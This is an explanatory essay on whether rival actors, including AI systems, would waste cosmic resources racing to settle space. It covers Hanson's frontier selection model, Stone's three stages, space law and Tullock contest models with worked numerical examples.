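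This argument doesn't require the leader to take more than its existing share. The essay leaves open whether the leader could, for example by turning 60 per cent of world output into more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Other countries might foresee the danger and insist on a proportional division. But the leader might benefit from arriving first, or convincingly promise not to interfere with others' territory.

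The essay suggests that a lead might also widen before anyone takes resources in space. If AI makes the growth rate rise with the size of an economy, output could follow Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. Suppose two isolated AI economies start with 60 and 40 per cent of the total. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger has 86 per cent of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent.

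Trade and copying could prevent this. If several smaller economies trade with each other, they grow as a single bloc, so a leader needs more than half of all output to leave them behind. Rivals can also copy inventions more cheaply than the leader can make them. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* describes copying as the most serious objection and leaves open whether a leader could stop it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replies that spying and leaks happen at human speed, too slow to help against a country developing technology a hundred times faster than normal. This reply is weaker for rival AI systems, since a slightly less advanced system could presumably copy at machine speed too.

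### Stone's three stages

Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* (2025) describes three successive contests. One actor might gain control of the future by dominating Earth, perhaps with superintelligent AI. If nobody does, rivals compete for the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins that contest either, they compete for other stars. Stone, who works on space governance, guesses that the long-term future is about 70 per cent determined on Earth and 30 per cent in the solar system, with only a "rounding error" left for the stars.

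Stone worries that a small early investment in the solar system could grow into an overwhelming advantage. Solar collectors in space can power machines that mine asteroids and build more collectors. Under his assumptions, the first actor's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival who noticed a 500-million-dollar project four years after it began would have to invest 40 billion dollars to catch up. Stone thinks an actor might disguise such a project as ordinary asteroid mining, although he is only about 20 per cent sure that anyone could do this, and then not for long.

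He also doubts that several owners could share the Sun peacefully. Each could shade its rivals' collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. The owners could then race inwards until someone's equipment could no longer shed enough heat, and the one with the best design might end up with most of the energy.

Stone compares two actors who set out in about 2040 to settle the galaxy. One heads straight for Alpha Centauri to build an industry there. The other first builds collectors around the Sun. Stone expects the second to do better because its plan would send probes across the galaxy sooner, cost less to start and be harder to disrupt. The second actor could also interfere with the lasers that push or slow its rival's craft. Sandberg similarly advises gathering nearby resources first, but in Stone's comparison those resources are in the solar system, and the second actor can also attack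 its rival from there.

Commenters questioned how large any lead would be. Stone expects a full swarm of collectors to take between 20 and 60 years, and acknowledges that he didn't justify this range in the essay. One commenter calculates that an industry starting with a million tonnes and doubling every month could take apart Mercury in about four years. The commenter argues that a year's lead would be decisive at that rate, but that every actor with the technology would know this and start at once. Another points out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that developing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

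Another commenter suspects that economic growth on Earth would produce a winner before anyone industrialized space. Stone replies that growth on Earth will eventually slow or reach a limit, and that an early start in space might still let an actor block others. But he is open to the idea that the solar-system stage hardly matters. He already thinks the contest for other stars hardly matters, though he says he may be in a minority.

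His low estimate for the stars is only for the chance that one actor first gains control there. Stone is still about 90 per cent confident that unchecked competition over the galaxy's resources would be a moral catastrophe. Under Sandberg's model, two systems could hold 60 and 40 per cent of the solar system in a stable division, but the larger owner could claim everything outside the solar system if each could see the other's plans and neither had reached the speed limit. The smaller one would then have good reason to bargain before the launches began.

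### Launchers and orbital computing

The closest thing to such a lead today is in rockets. In an interview for Forethought (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They consider whether the country could then keep its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to exclude others but not to use them.

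An early lead in launches could bring other advantages. Parrack and Davidson list scarce orbital slots, more chances to test and improve equipment, and better space robots. A country that can manufacture from material already in space needs to launch less from Earth. An essay in The Space Review argues that operators of large satellite networks are already using up launch availability, radio frequencies and orbital space fast enough to crowd out other users. These cases show that early arrivals can obstruct later ones near Earth, but they don't establish that anyone could keep a rival away from the whole Sun.

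Orbital data centres, which would run AI computers on solar power, could give AI companies a commercial reason to build in space. In Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, Parrack explains that the case for them depends on sunlight being stronger and nearly constant in space, and on Starship lowering launch costs towards 100 dollars per kilogram or less.

Cooling may be a smaller problem than it first appears. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that lightweight radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for radiators of the International Space Station's era. The lightweight radiators would make up only 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost, but nobody has yet deployed them at the necessary scale. If launches become cheap, chip supply may become the limit instead.

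These data centres would also rely on equipment from Earth. They could pay for cheaper rockets and larger solar arrays, but they would not provide the self-expanding industry that makes Stone's lead grow so quickly.

### What existing law allows

The Outer Space Treaty was written for states, long before anyone expected AI systems to compete for the Sun. It forbids national appropriation and bans the deployment of nuclear weapons in space (Prindle Institute, 2024). The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of "space resources"* explains that the treaty also prevents anyone from gaining an exclusive mine by claiming a property right in the ground. Lawyers still disagree about what counts as a "space resource" and whether a company may own material it has removed.

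Several governments have set up licensing systems for space resources without settling this question. Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos is space a private asset?* (2025) lists the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. It finds that no global body has clear authority over space resources, and that bringing them back to Earth for sale is not yet a viable business. The Artemis Accords also support extraction, but Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* notes that they aren't legally binding. Critics think the accords favour the United States, which already has a lead in reaching the Moon.

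The Moon Agreement of 1979 is stricter but has little force. It calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and requires an international system to manage them. According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, only 17 countries have ratified it, the major space powers have stayed out, and Saudi Arabia has withdrawn.

Stone believes building a swarm of solar collectors is currently legal. Spacecraft already gather sunlight near the Sun, American law allows asteroid mining, and two missions have brought back asteroid samples with little objection to their ownership. But sunlight for one spacecraft and small scientific samples are weak precedents for taking most of the Sun's output. Stone also acknowledges that many people read the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation "by means of use or occupation" as a ban on mining.

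Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests settling such questions before anyone has the technology to take large amounts of resources. Governments could require international approval for claims, or agree on limits that take effect once the space economy reaches 1 per cent the size of Earth's. New laws could also include a clause that requires international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allows such travel only for verified scientific purposes. Forethought expects little resistance to such a clause today because most of the governments and companies involved consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. For the same reason, they don't seriously discuss proposals to govern it.

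## Selection at the edge of an expanding civilization

In Sandberg's race, both groups send probes straight from home to their targets. If settlers move from star to star instead, each new colony launches the next probes, and small differences in speed can add up over thousands of launches. In a 1998 paper, Hanson works out which settlers would end up at the frontier, the moving edge of the settled region, after a very long time.

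Hanson wrote the paper mainly to predict what an alien civilization would leave behind, and he credits the central idea to a comment by Carl Feynman. In 1999 he reported that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper, but it apparently never appeared there.

### How a colony reproduces

In the model, a probe (Hanson calls it a seed) lands at an unoccupied star and founds a colony. The colony grows on local material, builds a batch of new probes and launches them all towards more distant stars. Whoever arrives first keeps the star. Each probe has to commit itself to one target, and if another settler already holds it, the probe is too weak to try elsewhere. The average number of a colony's probes that survive the flight is

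G = R(T − x/v) / [C(v, h) · A(bx)]

The terms are as follows:

- x is the distance each probe flies and v is its speed, so the flight takes x/v.
- T is the time from one landing to the next. T − x/v is therefore the time a colony spends at its star, including the time that the arriving probe needs to stop.
- R is the amount of resources the colony has by then, after it has paid for its launcher.
- C is the cost of launching one more probe with speed v and hardness h. Hardness is a probe's ability to survive the hazards of flight.
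- A is the number of probes a colony must launch for one to survive on average. It grows with the distance x and with b, the rate at which hazards destroy probes, which depends on their speed and hardness.

A colony with resources R launches R/C probes, where C is the resources each probe needs. One in A survives the trip, so the number of survivors is G = R/(C × A). If a colony has enough resources for 10,000 basic probes, builds a model that needs twice the resources, and loses all but one in 1,000 on the way, then G = 10,000/(2 × 1,000) = 5.

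### Why the fastest lineage leads

At the frontier almost every star is still empty, so nearly every surviving probe founds a colony. If G is greater than 1 there, the colonies multiply, and any of them can trade some of that growth for speed by launching sooner or sending its probes further. As long as its G stays at 1 or more, its descendants survive and replace the former leaders at the frontier. This can repeat until no surplus growth is left to trade. Hanson concludes that the settlers who stay in front are those whose strategy gives the highest average speed, x/T, while keeping G at 1 or more.

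In this example with invented numbers, every probe flies 20 light-years at half the speed of light, and one in 1,000 survives. A colony can launch 200 probes after 50 years at its star, 1,000 after 60, 2,000 after 80 and 4,000 after 160. Three lineages start with one colony each and differ only in how long they stay at each star. The table shows their average results after 1,200 years, assuming they always find empty stars.

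| Stay at each star | Survivors per colony (G) | Years per generation | Average speed | Distance covered | Colonies in the newest generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 years | 4 | 200 | 0.10c | 120 light-years | 4,096 |
| 80 years | 2 | 120 | 0.17c | 200 light-years | 1,024 |
| 60 years | 1 | 100 | 0.20c | 240 light-years | 1 |

The lineage that stays longest has the most colonies, but its newest ones are 120 light-years behind the frontier. A fourth lineage that left after 50 years would found one new colony for every five it had, so it would soon die out. It could survive by limiting its flights to 15.3 light-years, but it would then advance at 0.19c and fall behind the 60-year lineage.

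If an average of one probe per colony survives, and chance decides which ones do, a lineage that begins with a single colony has about a one in seven chance of lasting 12 generations. A takeover is much more likely to succeed if it starts from a larger group. If 100 colonies of the 80-year lineage switched to 60-year stays, their descendants would almost certainly last 12 generations, and after 1,000 years they would lead the rest by about 33 light-years.

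### Hard probes and late launches

At a stable frontier, only one of all the probes a colony launches survives to found another colony. Enormous growth at the stars makes up for enormous losses between them, so it is very valuable to harden probes against the dangers of the journey. If the danger per light-year is constant, survival falls exponentially with distance, so halving the danger reduces the number of probes needed to its square root. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain probes are equivalent to a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. A colony that would otherwise launch a trillion probes could therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each one to halve the danger.

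Those ratios depend on starting with a trillion probes. On the longest flights in *Eternity in six hours*, one probe in 31 survives, so halving the danger lowers the number needed only from 31 to about six.

Hanson also finds that colonists at the frontier don't launch until their local growth has begun to slow, again assuming constant danger. The best time to leave is when the number of probes a colony could launch is growing no faster than its average rate since landing. In the example, that number grows by about 17 per cent a year between the 50th and 60th years, and by 3.5 per cent a year over the next 20. The average over the first 60 years is about 12 per cent, so a colony that leaves at 50 gives up its most productive decade.

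Hanson suggests the same rule might apply to the first departure from the solar system. If early settlers follow a frontier strategy, they shouldn't leave in earnest until economic growth at home begins to slow. In a 2000 email, Hanson adds that they should probably also wait until technological progress has peaked, if that happens before growth in energy and mass runs into severe limits. He expects technology to come close to its physical limits within a thousand years, even at current rates of progress. This agrees with Sandberg's advice to wait for better engines, although a poorer rival could still have reason to leave early and in secret.

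### Colonies that fall behind

Random delays cause some colonies to fall behind the frontier, and their probes find more and more stars already taken. If G of a colony's probes survive the trip and each has a chance Q of landing at an open star, the colony founds G × Q new colonies on average. Hanson assumes that colonies that fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they value a new colony more the closer it is to the frontier.

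Under these assumptions, later generations fall further behind the frontier and grow more numerous. A new colony further back is worth less to its founders, who compensate by founding more. In the example, the frontier advances 24 light-years in 120 years, so a colony that takes that long to settle stars 20 light-years away places its new colonies 4 light-years further behind. If two of its probes survive and each has a 75 per cent chance of finding an open star, it founds 1.5 colonies on average, compared with one for a colony at the frontier.

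Later generations also stay longer at each star. If probe hardness is fixed, they send more probes at lower speeds, though always faster than the frontier moves. As open stars become scarce, colonies devote more resources to finding out which ones are free. If nine stars in ten are occupied, a probe that picks one at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it open. If its sender recognizes every open star and mistakes one occupied star in ten for an open one, the chance rises to 53 per cent.

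The model breaks down in this region if the danger per light-year is exactly constant, because a probe would always do better to fly on than to land among so many rivals, and none would ever land. Hanson attributes this to the assumption that colonists are indifferent to risk. His results for settlers behind the frontier require this danger to increase with distance.

Hanson first treats all stars as identical, then allows for different kinds. Settlers at the frontier choose only the kind of star that lets them advance fastest, while those further back accept poorer stars as the best ones fill up. Nearby colonies launch when their growth falls to the same cut-off rate, so colonies at rich stars stay longer before launching. Some colonists may remain after the main launch, perhaps because they are built into the launcher. If the launch has slowed local growth, these remaining colonists also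 want to leave as soon as possible.

### What burns and what remains

The settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth. Hanson's example is an asteroid with a good mix of elements and plenty of starlight. They turn such material into probes, nearly all of which fail on the way. They then move on, leaving behind most of the starlight, most of the mass of the stars, and large clouds of gas and dust, because collecting these would take too long to help them keep up.

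They also miss some good stars. Because later colonies must each found more than one successor, Q can't fall below 1/G. If no colony could land more than four probes, at least one landing in four would have to find an open star. If settlers chose targets at random, they could then occupy at most three quarters of the good stars, compared with about 97 per cent if they had the accurate detection described above.

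Hanson's summary of the paper describes lone untouched stars among large, almost lifeless regions, along with many used-up stars and crashed probes. He proposed that this might explain why astronomers see so much unused material. One survey he cites found that local matter intercepts less than 1 per cent of the light from each of 230 nearby Sun-like stars. The model also predicts that astronomers should find fewer resources suited to rapid growth than natural processes would produce, and should eventually see a distant "wall" of settlement.

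The paper doesn't estimate what share of all matter the settlers burn. R could be a tiny part of a star system or most of it, depending on how quickly the colonists can use different materials. Hanson's frontier might consume nearly all the easily used material but only a small fraction of the total mass. That would be compatible with Sandberg's conclusion that speed takes few resources compared with the space it opens up. The loss would still be large if that material were also the most useful for other purposes.

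More patient settlers might use the resources that the pioneers leave behind. Hanson's analysis leaves out slower settlers with different preferences, which he considers perhaps its most serious gap. In the example, the 160-year lineage would be such a group, and would have covered one eighth of the volume that the fastest lineage had reached. More generally, a second wave that moves at less than 79 per cent of the speed of the first will have covered less than half its volume. A correspondent suggested in 1998 that mutations among the pioneers would also produce "squatters" who settle behind them. Hanson found this plausible but hadn't modelled it, and didn't know how much mutation to expect.

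The programmer Hal Finney raised a related objection, that selection no longer affects colonies once the frontier is out of their reach, so nothing favours those that keep racing. Hanson replied that people trapped in a submarine on the sea floor would keep trying to escape even without hope of rescue, because evolution favoured ancestors who kept trying. This seems reasonable for creatures that value the chase itself, but an AI that raced only to secure resources for some other goal could stop once it calculated that it couldn't catch up, and use the resources around it instead.

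### Short hops and direct launches

Selection of this kind needs many generations. At 20 light-years per flight, settlers would need 5,000 flights to cross the Milky Way and, not counting the expansion of space, 770 million to reach the edge of the reachable universe. Sandberg identifies the number of generations as the main difference between Hanson's model and the plan in *Eternity in six hours*, which sends probes directly to each galaxy and so needs only a few generations.

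Armstrong and Sandberg argue that, apart from the risk of collisions, the furthest galaxies are as easy to reach as the nearest, because a probe coasts for longer. A zigzag route from star to star would take more time, and a probe launched at high speed does not need to stop to gather energy.

Under Hanson's own equations, direct launches are best if space is as safe as Armstrong and Sandberg assume. He lets settlers choose how far their probes fly, and the best distance grows as the danger falls. Under the dust estimate in *Eternity in six hours*, one probe in 31 survives a flight of 13.3 billion light-years. At that rate of loss, a colony that could launch 1,000 probes should choose flights of about 27 billion light-years. That is further than any probe can go, so a single flight would be enough to reach the edge of the reachable universe. With a thousand times as many dangerous grains,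 the best distance would be 27 million light-years, and reaching the edge would take about 570 flights.

When colonization takes only a few long flights, faster variants have little time to appear and displace the others. The speed of the original launches still matters because two rivals can aim at the same galaxy. The winner then depends on their resources and technology at home, as in Sandberg's race.

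*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that probes active during the journey would outcompete dormant ones. An active probe would gather material and copy itself in flight, and perhaps carry a whole society that could improve its engines. Suppose an active probe leaves 10,000 years after a dormant one, and both travel to the same galaxy at 99 per cent of light speed. The dormant probe arrives 10,000 years earlier (the post says 20,000), so its offspring can have spread no more than 10,000 light-years from the landing site before the active probe arrives. The active probe has become a broad swarm during the journey, so it reaches all parts of the galaxy at about the same time and can take most of it.

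The owner of the dormant probes could reduce this advantage by sending a few dozen to different parts of each galaxy. But if active probes did win, expansion would again take many generations, which direct launches avoid, and the pressure for speed would return. The post concludes that a large proportion of the reachable universe's resources, perhaps most, would be used as rocket fuel.

A commenter objects that the craft would have to bring everything it collected up to its own speed. The photon-rocket formula in the section on faster probes gives a rough idea of how much it could keep. At 99 per cent of light speed, even an ideal craft could keep only about 1 kilogram of every 14 it gathered and would have to turn the rest into exhaust. At 99.9 per cent, it could keep about 1 in 45. The commenter adds that such a small gain in speed isn't worth a detour to find fuel, since a route 1 per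 cent longer would cancel it.

The post's author replies that a craft could stop to refuel so rarely that it still averaged more than 90 per cent of light speed. Rivals would then compete to make fewer stops, which would mean fewer generations and less burning than continuous collection. The author assumes that anything physically possible can eventually be built and gives no design for collecting matter at these speeds, so the claim that most resources would burn is a conjecture.

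### Copies that don't change

Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary or change enough for selection to act on them. Finney (2000), in *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, questions this for engineered settlers. He doubts that any intelligent being would deliberately launch a wave that benefits no one, but accepts that ordinary colonization could gradually become one as colonies that emphasized speed came to dominate. A careful founder could prevent this by locking certain principles into its daughter colonies. Finney mentions a proposal from Foresight, a nanotechnology organization, to use cryptographic checks to stop replicators from evolving. He thinks such safeguards could plausibly last much longer than the expected history of the universe.

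Hanson answered that the obstacle is the difficulty of coordinating and committing. Firms that fix prices, for example, have a common interest in keeping them high, but each gains by secretly selling more at a lower price. A single colonizing agency could assign stars and take its time. But if a few "sooners" got ahead of it, they would always leave for the next star before its police arrived.

Finney's argument is the stronger one for a single AI that copies its goals exactly. No copy would become a sooner, and copies with the same goals would gain nothing by beating each other to a star. With two such AIs, each has a reason to hurry because the other might get ahead. Selection could then favour the faster of the two, but exact copying would prevent a third kind of settler with new goals from emerging. The slower AI could also change its launch schedule without changing its goals, since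 success in the model depends only on how long colonies stay and how fast and far they send their probes.

Exact copying might also have a disadvantage. When asked about AI or uploaded settlers, Hanson replied that the frontier is a very stable and "dumb" environment, where adaptability has little value. If probes are small, selection might remove burdensome extras such as "a memory of human desires". This pressure would be negligible for a 30-gram replicator, because a gigabyte describing its goals would weigh about 10⁻¹¹ grams at the storage density of DNA. But the largest probes in Osmanov's pulsar scheme weigh only about that much, so the smallest designs might have no room for such a description.

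### Ownership, defence and opposing waves

Hanson assumes that no one can enforce a claim to an empty star. One reason, which he discussed with the computer engineer Wei Dai in 1998, is the difficulty of catching offenders. Settlers at the frontier already move at the highest speed they can sustain, so according to Hanson, the resources needed to catch anyone who gets ahead of them rise roughly exponentially with the size of the lead.

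In the example above, a probe at half the speed of light would need 67 years to catch a frontier 20 light-years ahead that advanced at 0.2c. It would travel 33 light-years, and only one probe in 100,000 would survive the trip. If the frontier were 40 light-years ahead, the pursuer would need to send 10 billion probes to expect one to arrive.

Dai suggested that other settlers could attack the offenders' descendants wherever they met them. Hanson replied that these settlers would have to treat every probe that couldn't prove its ancestry as an offender, and that settlers who stayed ahead might not care. He also left property rights out of the model so that selection alone would predict how settlers behave. Including them would make the result depend on what the settlers value. In Hanson's 2008 essay, the mix of frontier behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a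 crucial era.

*Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Dai 1998) suggests that if large parts of the frontier belong to groups of settlers who each share a common ancestor, the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between groups. Each group would concentrate its resources there and might leave its interior relatively untouched. This description fits copies of one AI well. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to see. The amount of racing would also depend on where the borders lay. Two AIs that each took half the sky would meet along one boundary, but if they aimed at the same stars in every direction, they would race everywhere.

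The model also omits differences in the resources needed to defend stars. Finney expected frontier colonies to launch their probes first and then build defences, so that followers couldn't use the remaining resources to overtake them. Defences made only from leftover material wouldn't slow a lineage down, but holding resources back from the launch would. In the example, a colony that held back a tenth of its resources could launch 900 probes instead of 1,000. It would need slightly shorter flights to keep one survivor, so its lineage would advance about 1 per cent more slowly. Holding back half would slow it by about 6 per cent.

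Even the smaller difference would put the defenders 18 light-years behind after 10,000 years, so selection at the frontier would still work against them. But the undefended lineage could lose the stars behind it to anyone who followed. Hanson's model predicts only which lineage is in front, not which one holds territory.

Hanson says he hasn't modelled a meeting with a colonization wave from another source. He mentions such a meeting, along with gamma-ray bursts, as a danger that could affect a whole region at once. Colonists could reasonably be indifferent to losing single probes because they send so many, but they might take a risk to the whole region more seriously.

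Two AIs that set out from the same solar system would at first expand side by side. Their frontiers could still meet in almost every other galaxy if they sent probes there directly, the rivals' probes landed on opposite sides, and their descendants spread inwards. In a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, frontiers advancing at 0.2c would meet after about 250,000 years. As the gap closed, colonies would run out of unclaimed stars, and extra probes would become less useful. The colonies would then have reason to keep their remaining resources, either for their own use or to defend their territory against the rival.

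## How much of the prize a contest consumes

Hanson's model predicts which settlers will lead, but not what share of all resources they will use up. Sandberg calculates the resources that speed requires, without predicting how much rivals would choose to spend against each other. Economists study such choices with contest models, in which each player spends resources and everyone's spending determines each player's share of a prize. Wei Dai proposed a small model of this kind in a 2026 online discussion about whether a race for space would waste much.

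### Two players and a second galaxy

In Dai's example, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy that nobody owns. Each burns part of its half in the attempt, and wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it has burned. If player 1 burns c₁ and player 2 burns c₂, player 1 ends up with

(0.5 − c₁) + c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

The first part is what it keeps at home, and the second is what it wins.

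If player 1 burns a little more, it gains c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² times the extra amount in the second galaxy. When both have burned only 0.01 of a galaxy, the return is 25 to 1, so each wants to burn more. The return falls as they burn more, and reaches 1 to 1 when each has burned 0.25. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only how much it burns. If player 2 burns 0.25, player 1 ends up with 0.75 if it also burns 0.25, 0.69 if it burns 0.1, and 0.67 if it burns everything.

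Each player wins half of the second galaxy, the same share it would have had under a peaceful split, but ends up with three quarters of a galaxy in total instead of a whole one. The race destroys a quarter of what the two players could have had. Neither can prevent this by holding back alone, because a rival that burned even a thousandth of a galaxy unopposed would take the whole prize.

### Changing the assumptions

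Much of economics studies situations in which property rights are well defined and people trade voluntarily, as Corchón points out in *The theory of contests*. Contest theory suits unclaimed stars better. Dai's formula is a simple Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied "rent seeking", such as lobbying for a government favour. Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that the contestants spend trying to win it, and in Dai's example it is 50 per cent.

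The general version has n players, a prize of size V and an exponent r that describes how decisive spending is. Each player's share is its spending raised to the power r, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players. If one of two players spends twice as much as the other, it wins 53 per cent of the prize when r = 0.2, 67 per cent when r = 1 and 80 per cent when r = 2. Equal players that can afford it burn a total of

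rV(n − 1)/n,

as long as r is no greater than n/(n − 1). The table changes one feature of Dai's example at a time.

| Change to the example | Burned by each player | Burned in total | Share of all galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Ten players with a tenth of a galaxy each | 0.09 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Less decisive spending (r = 0.2) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5% |
| More decisive spending (r = 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
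| Unequal players (0.9 and 0.1 of a galaxy) | 0.22 and 0.10 | 0.32 | 16% |
| A prize of 100 galaxies | 0.5 | 1 | 1% |

Ten players together burn nine tenths of a galaxy to win one, which is close to the result in an open fishery, where competition uses up nearly all the profit. When there are two players and the exponent is 2, they burn as much as they win, so each would be just as well off if the second galaxy had never existed.

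Players waste less when their resources are unequal. The poorer player burns everything it has, but that is only 0.1 of a galaxy, so the richer player faces less opposition than in the original example, where each player faces 0.25. The poorer player still triples its holdings, whereas in Sandberg's transparent race the richer side takes everything.

A large prize makes the players burn more but lose a smaller share of the total. If two equal players hold one galaxy between them and compete for 100 more, both burn everything they own. Even then, each would burn more if it could, because it is still gaining 50 galaxies for every additional one it burns. Together they lose one galaxy out of 101. For two equal players and an exponent of 1, the proportional loss is greatest when the prize is twice their combined holdings, and it never exceeds a third in a single round.

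As the exponent rises, the contest approaches one in which the highest spender takes everything, like Sandberg's race below the speed limit. If equal players choose their spending at the same time, each has to randomize, because a rival could slightly outspend any amount it could predict. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* finds that their combined spending never exceeds the value of the prize on average. It does exceed that value in half of individual contests between two players, and in 44 per cent of those among very large groups.

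The same contest can consume almost no resources if the richer player sees its rival's spending before choosing its own. The richer player can then always spend slightly more, so a poorer player that knows this will save its resources and concede the prize. Secrecy therefore affects how much is wasted as well as who wins.

Human players behave roughly as the formula predicts when the exponent is 1. In laboratory contests that Millner and Pratt ran in 1989, two players together spent 56 per cent of the prize on average, compared with a predicted 50. When the exponent was 3, they spent 84 per cent. The formula would give 150 per cent for that exponent, but this is not an equilibrium, because a player would do better by spending nothing. These experiments are only weak evidence about AI systems, which might calculate better and want different things.

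A player's goals also affect how much it burns. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) shows that players can overspend on small prizes and underspend on large ones if each extra unit of winnings matters less to them than the last. Suppose winning x galaxies is worth as much to a player as keeping √x galaxies at home. Two such players would burn a total of 0.35 of a galaxy in a contest over one galaxy, instead of 0.5. In a contest over a hundredth of a galaxy, they would burn three and a half times the prize. An AI system that soon has enough distant galaxies for its purposes would therefore burn a smaller share of a large prize than of a small one.

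### When winnings pay for the next round

In a single round, the players can't burn more than they own at the start. If they can also burn what they win, the loss can keep growing.

Suppose one new galaxy comes within reach in each round, and the two players compete for it as before, each burning 0.25 of a galaxy. After ten rounds they have burned 5 of the 11 galaxies they have reached, and after a hundred rounds, 50 of 101. The share burned approaches half with two players and nine tenths with ten. With two players and an exponent of 0.2, it approaches one tenth.

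A contest can consume a small share of the prize if each prize is much larger than the one before. Two players with an exponent of 1 might burn 1 galaxy to win 100, then burn those 100 to win 10,000, and so on. They burn everything they hold in every round, but the total loss stays at about 1 per cent of the galaxies they have reached.

Which of these patterns applies depends on how far probes fly. If every flight covers the same distance, the settled region grows in shells. After the first few rounds, each shell contains only slightly more than the last, so two equal players lose about half of everything. If each round instead doubles the radius of the settled region, the new shell holds seven times as much as the space inside it. The players then burn everything they hold each round, but this is only an eighth of the new total. If each round multiplies the radius by ten, they lose a thousandth.

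These figures assume that the players can burn a whole galaxy before the next round begins, and that no agreement restrains them. They also leave out any damage from fighting.

### The 2026 exchange

The exchange began when Dai disagreed with Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety. Greenblatt thought rivals would burn only a small fraction of their resources even if they never negotiated. In his view, a very small fraction is enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the highest possible speed, so burning more wouldn't win a larger share. He wasn't very confident, and said he hadn't looked into the question seriously.

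Dai first answered by quoting a passage from a language model, according to which extra speed takes exponentially more energy, but kinetic energy rises in proportion to γ − 1. Another participant objected that the passage lacked numbers, and that beyond some speed, going faster would bring no meaningful advantage. Dai conceded that the passage wasn't conclusive.

The same participant pointed out that most matter lies between the starting point and the far edge of the reachable universe. By the time a probe has slowed down at a galaxy on the way and begun harvesting it, the frontier may be too far ahead for that energy to help.

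Dai then turned from the speed of ships to their number, arguing that a player might gain by sending more colony ships, along with warships and escorts. He also asked whether his critics were assuming that probes could fly directly across the universe, or that harvesting a star would take millions or billions of years. If direct flights were practical only up to, say, ten times the average distance between neighbouring galaxies, colonies in the middle would still have unclaimed targets within range. If they could also convert stars into energy quickly, they could compete for those targets. He gave his two-player example in the same reply because the participant shared Greenblatt's guess that rivals could do nearly as well as possible without burning a large fraction of all energy.

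Dai's argument can hold even if each probe requires few resources, because a player's share in his model depends on its spending relative to its rival's. If each probe required a tenth of the resources, both players could send ten times as many and would still burn a quarter of a galaxy each. Greenblatt's conclusion also requires that, beyond some number, extra probes no longer improve a player's chances. In the model, this means the exponent is close to zero at high levels of spending. That is plausible if a single probe can secure a star as soon as it lands, but not if a larger fleet can then take the star away.

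In the same discussion, Toby Ord said he had once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement of the galaxy would squander most of its resources, but had lowered the probability to about 30 per cent after looking into the subject. He noted that the fraction lost in Hanson's model could be less than a millionth. Settlers might use up most of the starlight emitted during the race, but this would be a tiny part of all the light the stars will ever emit.

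Ord gave three reasons to doubt that speed would consume most of the value: extra energy adds less and less speed near the speed of light, faster probes need more shielding, and a star is hard to use up quickly. He also thought that one or two flights could probably reach every star in a galaxy, leaving little time for selection to favour the fastest settlers, though he considered selection somewhat more of a problem between galaxies. He accepted that sending more and more craft to fight over each new system might still cause great waste, and said there were no strong arguments yet either way.

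Dai suggested that even a peaceful split could lose value, because the value of matter might grow faster than its quantity. His reason was that a black hole's entropy, and so its capacity to absorb waste heat, grows with the square of its mass. If value followed the same rule, two owners with one galaxy each would together have only half the value that a single owner of both could get. They could avoid this loss if they found a way to pool their matter and share the benefits.

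### Why Hanson and Sandberg reach different answers

In Sandberg's race, probes fly directly from home to their targets, so the race has essentially one round and the prize is far larger than what the rivals hold. Even if they burned a whole solar system, they would lose one part in 10²² of the stars within reach. A second round inside each galaxy might consume the system where the first probe landed, which is about one part in 10¹⁰ of a galaxy by Sandberg's star count.

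This conclusion holds however strongly spending affects the outcome. Once probes have reached their speed limit, each additional probe is just another chance to win, and each side's chance of winning follows the same formula as in Dai's example. Both sides may then burn everything they have, but only what they hold when they launch.

Hanson's settlers compete over thousands of short flights. A colony at the frontier spends all the resources it can use quickly, and on average gains one new colony with similar resources. In contest theory terms, the competition uses up the full value of the prize.

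That is twice the loss in Dai's two-player example, largely because selection favors settlers that get ahead of others, even if everyone ends up poorer. Suppose each of Dai's players wants to finish as far ahead of its rival as possible, instead of owning as much as possible. Burning more then helps a player both by increasing its own share and by reducing its rival's. Burning another unit adds more than one unit to a player's lead until each has burned 0.5, its whole half of the home galaxy.

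Leininger argues in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that a contest doesn't consume the whole prize when a finite number of players each choose the best fixed level of spending for themselves, apart from borderline cases such as two players with an exponent of 2. It can consume the whole prize when players' behaviour is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rivals with a different strategy cannot displace them. Hanson's selection argument therefore predicts more waste than we would expect from a contest between a few AI systems with fixed goals, even if both involve the same number of flights.

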